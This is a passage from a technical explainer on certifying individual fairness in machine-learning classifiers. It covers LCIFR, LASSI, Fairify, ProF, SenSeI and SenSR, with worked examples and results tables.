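$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_C(q(f(x)),y)+\gamma\,L_F(x,f(x))\right]$$

where $L_C$ is the task loss, $L_F$ the fairness loss and γ the fairness weight. Training goes through the data in batches of 256 people:

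1. Encode the batch and compute the task loss from the helper's predictions.
2. Hold the encoder fixed and search for a counterexample for each person.
3. Compute the fairness loss on the counterexamples and multiply it by γ.
4. Change the encoder and the helper by one small step that lowers the total.
5. After 100 passes through the data, keep the encoder.

Each encoder outputs 20 numbers. All have one hidden layer of 20 units except the Law School encoder, which has none. Ruoss and colleagues chose between these two designs and several fairness weights (γ) using validation data. They set γ to 10 for Adult, German Credit and Communities and Crime, 1 for COMPAS and Heritage Health, and 0.1 for Law School. The paper lists the weights searched as 10, 1, 0 and 0.01, presumably a misprint because 0.1 is missing. They trained with the Adam optimiser, using a weight decay of 0.01 and a learning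 rate that started at 0.01 and fell when validation results stopped improving.

A violation of 0.25 adds 2.5 to the total loss when the fairness weight γ is 10, but only 0.025 when γ is 0.1, which is small beside a typical task loss of a few tenths. When the weight is too low, the fairness loss stays well above zero while the task loss falls as it would without the fairness term. Ruoss and colleagues attribute the comparatively weak fairness results on Law School to its low weight.

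A weight that is too high can cause collapse, in which the model gives everyone the same decision. Balanced accuracy reveals this, but ordinary accuracy can hide it. On German Credit, with the rule that combines noise and gender, LCIFR's balanced accuracy was 49.8%, no better than guessing. Its ordinary accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 76.0% for the baseline and 71.0% for always predicting the more common label. A reviewer of the paper by Ruoss and colleagues complained that performance depends heavily on such choices and that the submitted version gave no guidance on them.

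### When later tasks are unknown

If the producer doesn't know what tasks the representation will be used for, LCIFR adds a decoder, as Madras and colleagues did, and the decoder's reconstruction error becomes a third term in the total loss.

The reconstruction loss partly conflicts with the fairness loss. The decoder needs gender in the representation to rebuild the gender column, but the fairness loss limits how much the representation may change when gender does. Madras and colleagues avoid this conflict by giving their decoder the protected attribute as an extra input, whereas LCIFR's decoder receives only the representation. One can test for leftover gender information by encoding a record and a copy with the gender changed. If the decoder reliably distinguishes the two, it is using differences that are smaller than δ or that the search has missed.

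Ruoss and colleagues tested the decoder on Heritage Health, using the rule that combines noise with changes in gender and age. They removed the columns for patients' main medical conditions, trained the encoder on the original mortality task, and trained new classifiers to predict five of the removed conditions. The table labels these conditions with the dataset's own codes.

| Task | Commoner label | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
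|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality index (original task) | 68.0% | 73.8% | 63.9% |
| MSC2A3 | 61.9% | 73.7% | 70.8% |
| METAB3 | 65.1% | 75.4% | 68.5% |
| ARTHSPIN | 67.9% | 75.4% | 66.0% |
| NEUMENT | 71.4% | 73.8% | 58.9% |
| RESPR4 | 72.5% | 72.4% | 56.0% |

The representation helped with the first three conditions, where accuracy was about 8 to 12 points higher than a baseline that always guesses the more common label. For RESPR4, the classifier was slightly less accurate than that baseline, and its balanced accuracy shows that the representation kept little useful information. Accuracy on the original task was 73.8%, compared with 80.7% for the encoder trained without a decoder. The experiment does not show how much of this loss comes from the decoder, because the encoder trained with one was also given fewer columns.

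### What the consumer has to do

An encoder that meets its target does not guarantee fair decisions, because a bank's cutoff can still fall between two similar people. LCIFR therefore requires the consumer to train a classifier $h$ whose decisions withstand shifts of up to δ in every coordinate:

$$\min_h\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\pi\|_\infty\le\delta} L_C(h(z+\pi),y)\right]$$

Here $z$ is a person's representation and π is the shift. As with the encoder, training alternates between finding the most damaging shift and adjusting the classifier to reduce the resulting loss. The consumer needs to know δ but not the similarity rule.

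With logistic regression, the worst shift is easy to compute. Suppose a bank approves applicants whose score, $3z_1-2z_2$ plus a constant, is above zero. At δ = 0.1, the worst shift for an approved applicant lowers $z_1$ and raises $z_2$ by 0.1 each, reducing the score by 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. An applicant with a score of 0.6 would still be approved after any permitted shift, but one with a score of 0.4 could be rejected. Training against these shifts favours smaller weights and leaves fewer applicants near the cutoff.

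LCIFR needs a consumer who is willing and able to train for robustness. A reviewer of the paper by Ruoss and colleagues pointed out that this makes it less widely applicable than encoders that hide group membership, whose consumers can train in any way they like. An uncooperative consumer could also exploit differences no larger than δ. For example, if an encoder gave every woman a first coordinate 0.1 higher than that of an otherwise identical man, it would meet a target of δ = 0.1, but a classifier with a large weight on that coordinate could still treat the two differently.

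The reviewer also asked what happens if the consumer skips this step, and the final paper includes the experiment. Ruoss and colleagues trained consumers with and without protection against shifts, under the combined rule and at five fairness weights from 0.001 to 10. They compared certified rates, the share of test individuals for whom a proof shows that everyone similar gets the same decision. With logistic regression, the protection raised the certified rate by at most about 7 points, and accuracy in that case fell by 0.5 points. Accuracy never fell by more than about 1 point. They attribute the small effect to the smooth decision boundary of logistic regression.

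Robust training had a much larger effect on a neural network with two hidden layers of 20 units each. On Heritage Health at γ = 1, it raised the certified rate from 34% to 70.8% and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. This is one network on one dataset, but it shows that a consumer with a flexible model cannot safely skip robust training. A consumer can look for unstable decisions without proofs by using the same kind of search to shift test vectors by up to δ and counting how many decisions change. Choosing a simpler model may help more than robust training, since logistic regression reached a certified rate of 97.3% on the same dataset with the same rule and fairness weight.

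## Certifying that similar people get the same decision

A search for unfair pairs can miss some, so LCIFR finishes with a proof for each person. The proof has two steps because the data producer holds the encoder and the data consumer holds the classifier. The producer computes how far from that person the encoder can place anyone similar to them, and the consumer checks whether a shift of up to that distance could change the classifier's decision. If it couldn't, everyone in the person's similarity set gets the same decision.

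### The producer's half

For a person $x$ with representation $z=f(x)$ and similarity set $S(x)$, the producer computes

$$\epsilon = \max_{x'\in S(x)} \|z-f(x')\|_\infty$$

This is the radius of the smallest box around $z$ that contains the representations of everyone similar to $x$. It differs from person to person, unlike the training target δ, and it can exceed δ because training doesn't always reach its target.

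The similarity set is usually infinite, so the producer can't find ε by listing people. Ruoss and colleagues instead write the rule and the encoder as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard solvers can find its exact maximum.

Suppose the rule lets gender vary and income differ by up to 0.3, and the person is a man with an income of 0.5. The program describes a similar person as follows:

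- Gender gets two variables, one for "man" and one for "woman". Each must be 0 or 1, and they must sum to 1. This rules out the half-man, half-woman records that the search can visit during training.
- Income gets one variable, which must be at least 0.2 and at most 0.8.
- A category that must match, such as occupation, gets variables fixed at the man's own values.

If a rule contains "or", each alternative gets a 0-or-1 variable that equals 1 exactly when the alternative holds, and these variables must sum to at least 1.

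The encoder's weighted sums are already linear. Its ReLU units are not, because a ReLU turns a weighted sum $t$ into $\max(t,0)$. If $t$ always lies above 0, or always below, the output is simply $t$ or 0. Otherwise, let $l$ and $u$ be the lowest and highest values $t$ can take. A variable $i$, which must be 0 or 1, then selects the right half of the function:

$$0 \le v \le u\,i, \qquad t \le v \le t-l\,(1-i)$$

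When $i=1$, these constraints force the output $v$ to equal $t$, and when $i=0$ they force it to equal 0. In the paper, the first constraint has $t$ in place of $u$, which would make it nonlinear.

Suppose the encoder has one output, which applies a ReLU to income after subtracting 0.4 if the person is a woman. The man's output is 0.5. Among people similar to him, the ReLU's input $t$ ranges from −0.2 (a woman with an income of 0.2) to 0.8 (a man with an income of 0.8). Their outputs therefore range from 0 to 0.8. The farthest from his is 0, so ε = 0.5. With 20 outputs, the producer solves one such program for each and keeps the largest result.

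### The consumer's half

The consumer receives $z$ and ε and doesn't need the similarity rule or the original record. For each label the classifier did not choose, the consumer finds the maximum, over the box around $z$, of that label's score minus the chosen label's score. If every maximum is below zero, the decision is the same everywhere in the box. Finding these maxima takes another mixed-integer program for a neural network, but only simple arithmetic for logistic regression.

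Suppose a bank approves applicants whose score, $1.5z_1-0.5z_2-0.3$, is above zero. An applicant at $z=(0.6,\,0.2)$ scores 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.5. At the worst point in the box, $z_1$ is lower by ε and $z_2$ is higher by ε, which reduces the score by (1.5 + 0.5)ε = 2ε. The bank can therefore certify the approval if ε is below 0.25. For example, the worst score is 0.1 when ε is 0.2, but −0.1 when ε is 0.3.

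A certificate means that similar people get the same decision, but that decision may be wrong. Under the noise rule on Adult, LCIFR certified 97.8% of test people and had an accuracy of 81.4%, so at least 16% of test people received a wrong decision that was certified.

### People without a certificate

The applicant with ε = 0.3 may still be treated fairly, because the box can contain points where the encoder places nobody similar. Suppose it places everyone similar to the applicant on the straight line from (0.3, −0.1) to (0.9, 0.5). The scores at the two ends are 0.2 and 0.8, so the bank approves all of them. The proof fails at the corner (0.3, 0.5), which is far from the line. The bank can't know that nobody similar is there, since it received only the centre and radius of the box.

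Checking the encoder and classifier together would settle such cases, but one party would need the similarity rule and both models. LCIFR gives up some certificates to keep the producer and consumer independent. Its certified rate is therefore a lower bound on the share of people who get the same decision as everyone similar to them. A proof can also fail because of a similar record that matches no real person, since the rule covers every permitted combination of values.

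The consumer has to trust the producer's ε. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if the producer deliberately learns a discriminatory representation or ignores the similarity rule.

### Certified rates by rule

Ruoss and colleagues compared LCIFR with a baseline trained without the fairness loss. Both used logistic regression as the final classifier. All figures are percentages of the test set.

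| Rule | Dataset | Certified, baseline | Certified, LCIFR | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, LCIFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Adult | 59.0 | 97.8 | 83.0 | 81.4 |
| | COMPAS | 32.1 | 79.0 | 65.8 | 63.4 |
| | Communities and Crime | 7.4 | 66.9 | 84.4 | 83.1 |
| | German Credit | 71.0 | 97.5 | 76.5 | 74.0 |
| | Heritage Health | 75.4 | 97.8 | 80.8 | 81.1 |
| | Law School | 57.9 | 69.2 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
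| Categorical | Adult | 79.9 | 100 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| | COMPAS | 90.9 | 100 | 65.6 | 66.3 |
| | Communities and Crime | 78.3 | 100 | 84.4 | 83.9 |
| | German Credit | 88.5 | 100 | 76.0 | 75.5 |
| | Heritage Health | 64.1 | 99.8 | 80.7 | 80.9 |
| | Law School | 25.6 | 51.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Categorical and noise | Adult | 47.5 | 97.6 | 83.3 | 81.3 |
| | COMPAS | 30.9 | 75.6 | 65.6 | 63.7 |
| | Communities and Crime | 6.2 | 63.3 | 84.4 | 81.5 |
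| | German Credit | 68.0 | 95.5 | 76.0 | 70.0 |
| | Heritage Health | 24.7 | 97.3 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| | Law School | 11.6 | 28.9 | 84.4 | 84.5 |
| Conditional | Adult | 49.3 | 94.6 | 83.0 | 80.9 |
| | German Credit | 65.0 | 96.5 | 76.5 | 73.5 |
| | Law School | 46.4 | 62.6 | 84.3 | 86.9 |
| Within-group rank | Law School | 56.5 | 76.9 | 84.2 | 84.2 |

The certified rate rose in every row. The largest gain was 72.6 points, on Heritage Health under the combined rule, where accuracy didn't change. Accuracy fell 6 points on German Credit under the combined rule because the model had collapsed, and it fell by no more than 3 points in any other row.

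The categorical rule is the easiest to satisfy. LCIFR certified everyone on four datasets, with accuracy within 0.7 points of the baseline, but it certified only 51.1% of people on Law School. A producer could certify everyone under this rule by deleting the columns the rule allows to vary, because similar people would then have identical records. These results therefore show the method works as intended, but they are weak evidence that anyone needs it.

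Rules with a numerical tolerance are a better test, since deleting the numerical columns would discard much of what the classifier needs. On Adult, LCIFR raised the certified rate under the combined rule from 47.5% to 97.6% and lowered accuracy by 2 points. About 360 of the 15,060 people in the test set had no certificate, few enough for staff to review individually. Communities and Crime started with the lowest certified rate, 6.2%, probably because so many of its columns are numerical and can all shift at once. LCIFR raised that rate to 63.3%.

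Ordinary accuracy underestimates the loss in predictive performance on unbalanced data. For Adult under the combined rule, balanced accuracy fell by 3.9 points, from 74.7% to 70.8%. For German Credit under the noise rule, it fell by 8.8 points, while ordinary accuracy fell by 2.5. For Law School under the conditional rule, ordinary accuracy rose by 2.6 points, but balanced accuracy fell by 1.8.

Ruoss and colleagues also certified the classifiers from the Heritage Health transfer experiment. The producer needs to compute ε only once per person because ε depends on the encoder, not on the task.

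| Task | Balanced accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| MSC2A3 | 70.8% | 86.1% |
| METAB3 | 68.5% | 93.6% |
| ARTHSPIN | 66.0% | 93.7% |
| Mortality index (original task) | 63.9% | 96.9% |
| NEUMENT | 58.9% | 97.1% |
| RESPR4 | 56.0% | 98.4% |

In every case, the certified rate is higher where balanced accuracy is lower. A classifier that gives almost everyone the same answer has few people near its cutoff, so it is easy to certify. The 98.4% for RESPR4 therefore mostly reflects how little the classifier learned, and MSC2A3 is the more convincing success, although its certified rate is the lowest.

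### The cost of exact proofs

On a desktop computer, certification took an average of 0.02 seconds per person on Law School, 0.28 on German Credit, 0.29 on Adult, 0.35 on COMPAS, 0.68 on Heritage Health and 1.23 on Communities and Crime. A bank could therefore certify each decision as it makes it. But these encoders are very small, with at most 20 hidden units.

Ruoss and colleagues trained a larger encoder, with 200 hidden units and 200 outputs, on Adult under the noise rule. Its accuracy was 82.8%. The exact solver certified 92.6% of people but took 31.9 seconds per person, so the whole test set would take more than five days. A relaxed version certified 91.4% and took 1.13 seconds per person.

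The relaxation lets the 0-or-1 variables take any value in between, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. In the income example above, a weighted sum of 0.2 produces an output of exactly 0.2, but with a fractional $i$, the constraints allow anything from 0.2 to 0.32. Because the relaxed program includes some outputs that the encoder can't produce, it may overestimate ε but never underestimates it. Any certificate it issues is therefore valid, though it may fail to certify some cases that qualify.

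### Images

For photographs, a regulator can't write a rule for which people count as similar in terms of pixels, and exact solvers are too slow for image networks. Peychev and colleagues' method, LASSI, addresses both problems.

LASSI defines similarity with Glow, a generative model that can turn an image into a vector and back into the same image. To find a direction for an attribute such as pale skin, it averages the vectors of images labelled with that attribute and subtracts the average for the other images. Moving a face's vector along this direction makes the skin gradually paler or darker. The similarity set is the line segment along this direction within a fixed distance of the original vector, so it is simple to describe even though it corresponds to infinitely many images. During training, LASSI samples random points on the segment and penalises the one whose representation is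 farthest from the original's.

LASSI certifies with smoothing instead of a solver. Smoothing runs a network on many randomly perturbed copies of its input. If two inputs are close, their perturbed copies overlap heavily, so the typical results can't differ much. The producer outputs the centre of a small ball that contains at least half of the perturbed representations, and calculates a radius $d_{cs}$ around that centre that contains the outputs for everyone on the line. The consumer takes the most common decision over perturbed representations and calculates a radius $d_{rs}$ within which that decision can't change. LASSI issues a certificate if $d_{cs}$ is smaller than $d_{rs}$.

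Both radii come from random samples, so the guarantee is probabilistic. If each calculation has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the certificate is valid with at least 98% probability. It applies to the smoothed model, so the consumer has to use that model. Evaluating one image took up to 6 seconds, so Peychev and colleagues tested only 312 CelebA images.

When the task was to predict whether a person is smiling and skin tone was the attribute to ignore, the certified share of images was 0.6% for an ordinary model and 98.0% for LASSI. Accuracy was 86.3% for the ordinary model and 85.9% for LASSI. Adding generated similar faces to the ordinary model's training data raised its certified share to only 12.2%. When the similarity rule let skin tone, age and blond hair vary together, the certified share was 0% for the ordinary model and 86.5% for LASSI.

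Much of this gain depends on how the regulator defines the direction. Peychev and colleagues also tried a direction perpendicular to the boundary of a linear classifier that detects pale skin. With this direction, the ordinary model's certified rate was 34.0%, and adding generated faces raised it to 90.3%, compared with 98.8% for LASSI. The certificate also covers only faces on the line. Glow may not generate every face that people would consider similar, and moving along the direction may change other features that correlate with pale skin. Peychev and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates may not always transfer to the real world.

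### One person or every possible person

LCIFR and LASSI prove only local fairness, so the certified rate for a test set doesn't guarantee that a new applicant will get the same decision as similar people. The producer and consumer would have to repeat the proof for that applicant to establish this. Global fairness requires that every pair of similar people in the input space get the same decision.

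*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) tries to prove global fairness for neural networks that are already trained. In its basic definition, two people are similar if they differ only in protected attributes. The proof is harder than a local one because neither person is fixed, so the solver needs two copies of the network and twice as many input variables. Each ReLU can be on or off, so $n$ of them give up to $2^n$ cases. Fairify divides the input space into regions and removes units that are always off within a region. If the solver still can't decide, Fairify also removes units that seem to be almost always off. A proof then covers only the trimmed network, which the owner would have to use instead of the original.

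The Fairify paper tests 25 networks with 10 to 318 units, trained on Adult, German Credit or a bank's marketing records. A standard solver determined the fairness of only one of them in 30 hours. Fairify did so for 19, in 30 minutes each, and found all 19 unfair. It reached no answer for the other six, so it proved none of the 25 fair. The paper calls the 19 networks "verified", but this means only that Fairify reached an answer.

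A network fails if it has even one unfair pair, so this result does not show that unfairness was common. In one German Credit network, Fairify proved 199 of 201 regions fair and found an unfair pair in each of the other two. The network's owner can use a partial result like this to locate the problem. On the Adult networks, Fairify checked less than 5% of the regions in the time allowed.

*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) searched the same 25 networks for unfair pairs. The method runs a real record through the network and notes which units switch on. It then uses a solver to find a change to the protected attribute that would alter which units switch on, and repeats this until the decision changes or no options remain. Starting from 1,500 records, it found unfair pairs in 23 networks, including five that Fairify had left undecided.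 It missed the German Credit network with two bad regions, where random sampling had also found no unfairness. Together, the two studies found unfair pairs in 24 of the 25 networks.

Huang and colleagues then tested three networks that earlier methods had retrained to reduce bias. In random samples, the share of people whose decision changed with the protected attribute had fallen from 9.33% to between 1.00% and 2.61%. Their extended tool, PyFair, which uses two copies of the network, still found an unfair pair of people in all three. PyFair can also prove a network fair if it has time to explore every case. To test this ability, they made five networks fair by setting the weights on the protected attribute to zero. PyFair proved only the two smallest fair within the 1,800-second limit, and one of those proofs took 1,798 seconds. Even a completed proof covers the network's mathematics but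 not the rounding errors of the computer that runs it.

Global fairness in this sense is hard to prove but easy to achieve, because leaving out the protected column guarantees it. Leaving out that column does nothing about proxies such as shopping habits. Biswas and Rajan also define a relaxed version that allows small differences in other columns, such as five years in age. Under such a rule, a globally fair model would have to ignore age entirely, because chains of similar people link any two ages, so local proofs are more useful.

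### Starting fair and staying fair

Zhang and Sun try to avoid having to verify a trained network. They start with a provably fair network and train it in a way meant to keep it fair. The starting networks have random weights close to zero, and Fairify proved all six fair in 2 to 38 minutes. On Adult, COMPAS, Heritage Health and Law School, the starting network's accuracy equals the share of the more common label, so it probably gave everyone the same answer, which would make its fairness easy to prove.

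During training, the method applies randomised response to the protected attribute. The technique comes from surveys on sensitive topics, in which people answer at random some of the time so that no single answer gives them away. If the attribute has $m$ possible values, each training step uses the true value with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{c}}{e^{c}+m-1}$$

and otherwise one of the other values at random. Zhang and Sun call the constant γ, but it has nothing to do with LCIFR's fairness weight. For two values, $c=0$ gives a coin toss, and $c=2$ keeps the true value 88% of the time.

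Suppose gender is recorded as −1 or +1 and the network's output doesn't yet depend on it. The correction to a weight on the gender column is then proportional to the recorded gender. If a coin toss sets the recorded gender, positive and negative corrections are equally likely and cancel on average, so training doesn't systematically push the network to start using gender. For more complicated networks, Zhang and Sun choose $c$ by solving equations that set the average corrections to zero. They can certify the training step only if a solution exists.

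The paper concludes that the trained network is guaranteed to be fair, but the proof needs several assumptions:

- Each training step must be small, because the proof treats the network as linear over the step. It does not bound the errors that build up over thousands of steps.
- The variance of the units' values must approach zero.
- The corrections cancel only on average. A larger sample makes a big deviation less likely but can't rule it out.
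- The starting network must give the same numerical output for every value of the protected attribute. Fairify checks only that the decisions agree.

The last assumption matters most for a global guarantee. Suppose a starting network outputs 0.5 for men and 0.5001 for women, and the cutoff is zero. Fairify would correctly call it fair, since everyone gets the same decision. If training then moves some people's outputs close to the cutoff but leaves the 0.0001 difference, a man just below the cutoff and an otherwise identical woman just above it will get different decisions.

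Zhang and Sun ran the verifier only on the starting networks. They tested the trained networks by changing the protected attribute of each person in the test set, and no decision changed. This is good evidence that unfair pairs are rare, but Huang and colleagues found such pairs in networks where random sampling had found none. Running Fairify on the trained networks would have tested the claim directly.

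### Repairing a trained network

An owner who already has an unfair network may prefer to repair it. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) present ProF, which guarantees fairness for a chosen list of people. For each person on the list, ProF first calculates upper and lower bounds on the values that reach the network's last layer for everyone similar to that person. It then adjusts the earlier layers to narrow these bounds, using a few hundred ordinary training records to preserve accuracy. Finally, a mixed-integer program finds the smallest change to the last layer that puts each person on the list on the same side of the cutoff as everyone similar to them.

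The bounds are loose, like LCIFR's box. In a small example in the paper, treating each unit's range separately gives a lower bound of −1.8 on the output, although no input produces less than −0.6. A repair based on these bounds would change the network more than necessary. ProF therefore tracks how the units depend on the same inputs, which gives tighter bounds.

Ma and colleagues repaired networks for Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and bank marketing in nine settings, each with a list of 100 people from the training data. Before the repair, an average of 9.22% of the people on the list had someone similar who got a different decision. After it, none did, as the method guarantees. Across the full datasets, the share fell from 10.56% to 0.43%, a reduction the method does not guarantee. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.27 percentage points, and a repair took about 18 seconds.

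The worst case was COMPAS with age as the protected attribute, where 44.86% of people could get a different decision if their age changed. The repair reduced this to 0.49% and lowered accuracy from 73.85% to 70.28%. When similar people could differ slightly in one other column, such as by one hour of work per week on Adult, ProF again removed all unfairness on the list and left an average of 0.52% across the full datasets. Someone outside the list would still need an individual check.

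## Training a classifier with SenSeI

SenSeI (Sensitive Set Invariance) adds a fairness penalty while training the classifier that makes the decisions. The penalty measures how much the classifier's output can change, on average over everyone, when people move to nearby points under the fair metric. LCIFR instead certifies fairness for one person at a time.

### A budget for moving people

*SenSeI* calls its definition distributional individual fairness. Let $h$ be the classifier, $d_X$ the fair metric and $d_Y$ a distance between outputs. The penalty is

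$$R(h)=\sup_{\Pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\Pi}\left[d_Y(h(X),h(X'))\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\Pi}\left[d_X(X,X')\right]\le\epsilon$$

Here $X$ is a person from the population and Π is a plan that assigns each person a counterpart $X'$, possibly at random. $R(h)$ is the largest average change in output that a plan can cause while moving people by at most ε on average. The model meets the definition at tolerances ε and δ if $R(h)\le\delta$. The user chooses ε in advance, whereas an LCIFR producer computes a separate ε for each person.

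The résumé experiment is a special case in which the only permitted change is a new name. $R(h)$ is the worst case over every change that the budget permits.

The definition is weaker than Dwork and colleagues' version. Their inequality covers every pair of people at every distance, while $R(h)$ is an average at the single scale ε. If 1% of people have a comparable counterpart whose output differs by 1, and nobody else's output can change, $R(h)$ is only 0.01.

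Distributional individual fairness is stricter in one respect, because a transport plan can move some people further than others. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose income is above a cutoff, and each of 100 applicants is 0.5 away from it. Distance is the squared difference in income and ε is 0.01. A test that checked each applicant separately would let everyone move by at most 0.1, so nobody would reach the cutoff and the lender would pass. Distributional individual fairness instead limits the total squared distance across all 100 applicants to 1. Each crossing uses 0.25 of that total, so four applicants can cross if the other 96 don't move, and $R(h)$ is 0.04.

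Markov's inequality connects the two versions. Moving each person to their own worst counterpart within ε is one of the plans that the budget permits, so the average change it causes can't exceed $R(h)$. If an average of nonnegative numbers is at most δ, then at most a share δ/τ of them can be τ or more. Therefore, if $R(h)\le\delta$,

$$P\left(\sup_{d_X(X,x')\le\epsilon} d_Y(h(X),h(x'))\ge\tau\right)\le\frac{\delta}{\tau}$$

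If $R(h)$ is 0.01 and $d_Y$ is the squared difference in output, then at most 25% of people have a counterpart within ε whose output differs by 0.2 or more, since 0.2² is 0.04 and 0.01/0.04 is 0.25. Lowering this bound to 1% would require an $R(h)$ of 0.0004. We can't tell from the bound which people have such a counterpart.

### A price for moving people

No computer can try every plan, but Yurochkin and Sun prove that the penalty has an equivalent form that is easier to compute:

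$$R(h)=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\left\{\lambda\epsilon+\mathbb{E}\left[r_\lambda(h,X)\right]\right\},\qquad r_\lambda(h,x)=\sup_{x'}\left\{d_Y(h(x),h(x'))-\lambda\,d_X(x,x')\right\}$$

Mathematicians call this the dual. The number λ is a price per unit of distance and has nothing to do with the fairness weight ρ. At a given price, each person's search for the worst counterpart is independent of everyone else's. The theorem requires the expression inside the second pair of braces to be continuous. The full training problem is then

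$$\min_{h}\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(Y,h(X))+\rho\left(\lambda\epsilon+r_\lambda(h,X)\right)\right]$$

where $\ell$ is the task loss. Everything inside the expectation belongs to a single person, so a random batch of people gives an estimate of the whole.

As an example, let the output be $0.5s+u$, where $s$ is a protected attribute recorded as −1 or +1 and $u$ is a number that summarises the rest of the record. The metric ignores $s$, so the distance between two people is the squared difference in $u$. The output distance is also a squared difference, and ε is 0.01. Flipping $s$ changes the output by 1 and costs nothing. Moving $u$ by $v$ in the same direction changes the output by a further $v$ and costs $\lambda v^2$, so the search maximises $(1+v)^2-\lambda v^2$. For λ above 1, the best move is $v=1/(\lambda-1)$, which gives $r_\lambda=\lambda/(\lambda-1)$. The quantity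 to minimise over λ is therefore

$$0.01\lambda+\frac{\lambda}{\lambda-1}$$

Its lowest value is 0.11 + 1.10 = 1.21, at λ = 11. At that value of λ, each person's $u$ moves by 0.1, which uses exactly the permitted distance of 0.01, and the penalty equals $(1+0.1)^2$.

If training removes the weight on $s$, the output is just $u$ and the penalty falls to 0.01. To reduce the penalty further, the model must also respond less to $u$. A large fairness weight therefore weakens the model's response to legitimate information as well as to the protected attribute.

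The penalty also depends on the scale of the outputs. Dividing $0.5s+u$ by ten lowers the penalty from 1.21 to 0.0121, although a lender who approves everyone above zero would make the same decisions. The task loss discourages this shrinkage because it is lower for confident correct predictions. The scale dependence affects Yurochkin and Sun's experiments, in which $d_Y$ is the mean squared difference between logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. A change in logit from 0 to 2 raises a probability from 50% to 88%, and a change from 6 to 8 raises it from 99.75% to 99.97%, but the penalty is the same for both.

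### The training loop

SenSeI repeats these steps until the loss stops improving:

1. Draw a random batch of people with their labels.
2. Hold the model fixed and search for each person's worst counterpart $x'$ at the current price λ.
3. Compute $\bar d$, the average distance between the people and their counterparts, and update the price to $\max\{0,\;\lambda-\eta\rho(\epsilon-\bar d)\}$, where η is the step size.
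4. Hold the counterparts fixed and change the model by one small step that lowers the task loss plus ρ times the output distance between each person and their counterpart.

Step 3 corrects the multiplier on distance when it is too low or too high. In the example, a multiplier of 5 lets the search move $u$ by 0.25, a distance of 0.0625, which is over six times the budget, so step 3 raises the multiplier. At 21, the search moves $u$ by only 0.05, so step 3 lowers it. Once the multiplier settles at 11, the penalty's gradient is 4.4 for the weight on $s$, the protected attribute, and 0.22 for the weight on $u$, so the penalty's effect in step 4 is twenty times as strong on the weight on $s$.

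The search in step 2 first moves only along the sensitive directions, which add nothing to the fair distance, and then in any direction. On Adult, each stage takes 50 steps, and SenSeI repeats both stages for each of 200,000 model updates. On Bias in Bios, the stages take 50 and 10 steps. For Toxic Comments, Yurochkin and Sun set ε to 0 and skipped the second stage, so the search moved only along the sensitive directions. In the text experiments, the search runs over BERT vectors, so it may stop at a vector that no real sentence produces, much as LCIFR's search can stop at a mixture of two categories.

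### How far the guarantee reaches

Training measures the penalty on a sample of $n$ people, which gives an estimate $\hat R(h)$. The generalisation theorem limits its distance from the population value. With probability at least $1-t$, every model $h$ in the chosen class satisfies

$$|\hat R(h)-R(h)|\le\frac{48\left(J+D_XD_Y/\epsilon\right)}{\sqrt n}+D_Y\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/t)}{2n}}$$

where $J$ measures how varied the class of models is, and $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the largest possible distances between people and between outputs. Because the bound covers all the models at once, an owner may check $\hat R(h)$ after training on the very data that trained the model. A corollary says that if the class contains a model with a low total loss, the model with the lowest total on the training data will do nearly as well in the population. The training loop carries a weaker promise: for smooth models it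 converges to a point where small changes no longer help, which need not be the best model.

The theorem describes what happens as the sample grows, and its bound is far too loose to serve as a certificate in practice. Suppose $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are both 1, so $R(h)$ can't exceed 1, and ε is 0.01, the value used for Adult. With about 36,000 people in the training set, the term that contains ε alone is about 25. Lowering it to 0.1 would take 2.3 billion people. When ε is 0, as in the Toxic Comments experiment, the bound is infinite.

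The theorem also assumes an exact value of $\hat R(h)$, but a gradient search can miss the worst counterpart and underestimate the penalty. Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness*, point out that developers of such training methods usually ignore this problem. Their own test fixes the number of search steps in advance, and its statistical conclusions apply to that exact procedure. It divides a model's loss after the search by its loss before, and rejects the model as unfair if the lower confidence limit for the average ratio exceeds 1.25, a threshold they derive from the four-fifths rule in American employment law.

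Maity and colleagues ran the test on Adult with 500 search steps and ten repetitions. The confidence limit averaged 3.68 for an ordinary network and 1.02 for SenSR. The test rejected the ordinary network every time and never rejected SenSR. A network trained for group fairness did worse than the ordinary one, at 5.71. A rejection is stronger evidence than a pass, because a search that stops early can overlook unfairness. The test also measures loss, which SenSR trains on, and these results don't cover SenSeI.

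*Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (2023) replaces the search for each person's worst change in output with a proved upper bound, so a poor search can't make a model look fairer than it is. Its definition of fairness differs somewhat from SenSeI's. It allows the observed people to shift by a limited average amount, then averages the worst change in output near each shifted person. The proof covers the observed sample, and a separate statistical bound limits the difference from the population.

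### SenSR and counterfactual logit pairing

SenSR uses the same price mechanism as SenSeI, but it looks for a high loss where SenSeI looks for a change in output. It solves

$$\min_h\;\sup_{P':\,W(P,P')\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{P'}\left[\ell(Y,h(X))\right]$$

where $P$ is the distribution of the data and $W$ is the earthmover distance under the fair metric, which forbids any change to a label. In practice SenSR moves each training person to the comparable point where the model's loss is highest, and trains the model on that point with the person's original label.

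Suppose someone's true label is "yes", the model gives them a probability of 0.9, and their worst counterpart gets 0.6. SenSR trains on the counterpart's log loss, 0.51. SenSeI trains on the person's own loss, 0.11, plus ρ times the squared gap between the two logits (3.2). If the probabilities are swapped, the counterpart's loss is lower than the person's, so SenSR does what ordinary training would do, while SenSeI still adds the same penalty. SenSR therefore responds to unequal treatment only where the counterpart gets a worse prediction than the person in the training data.

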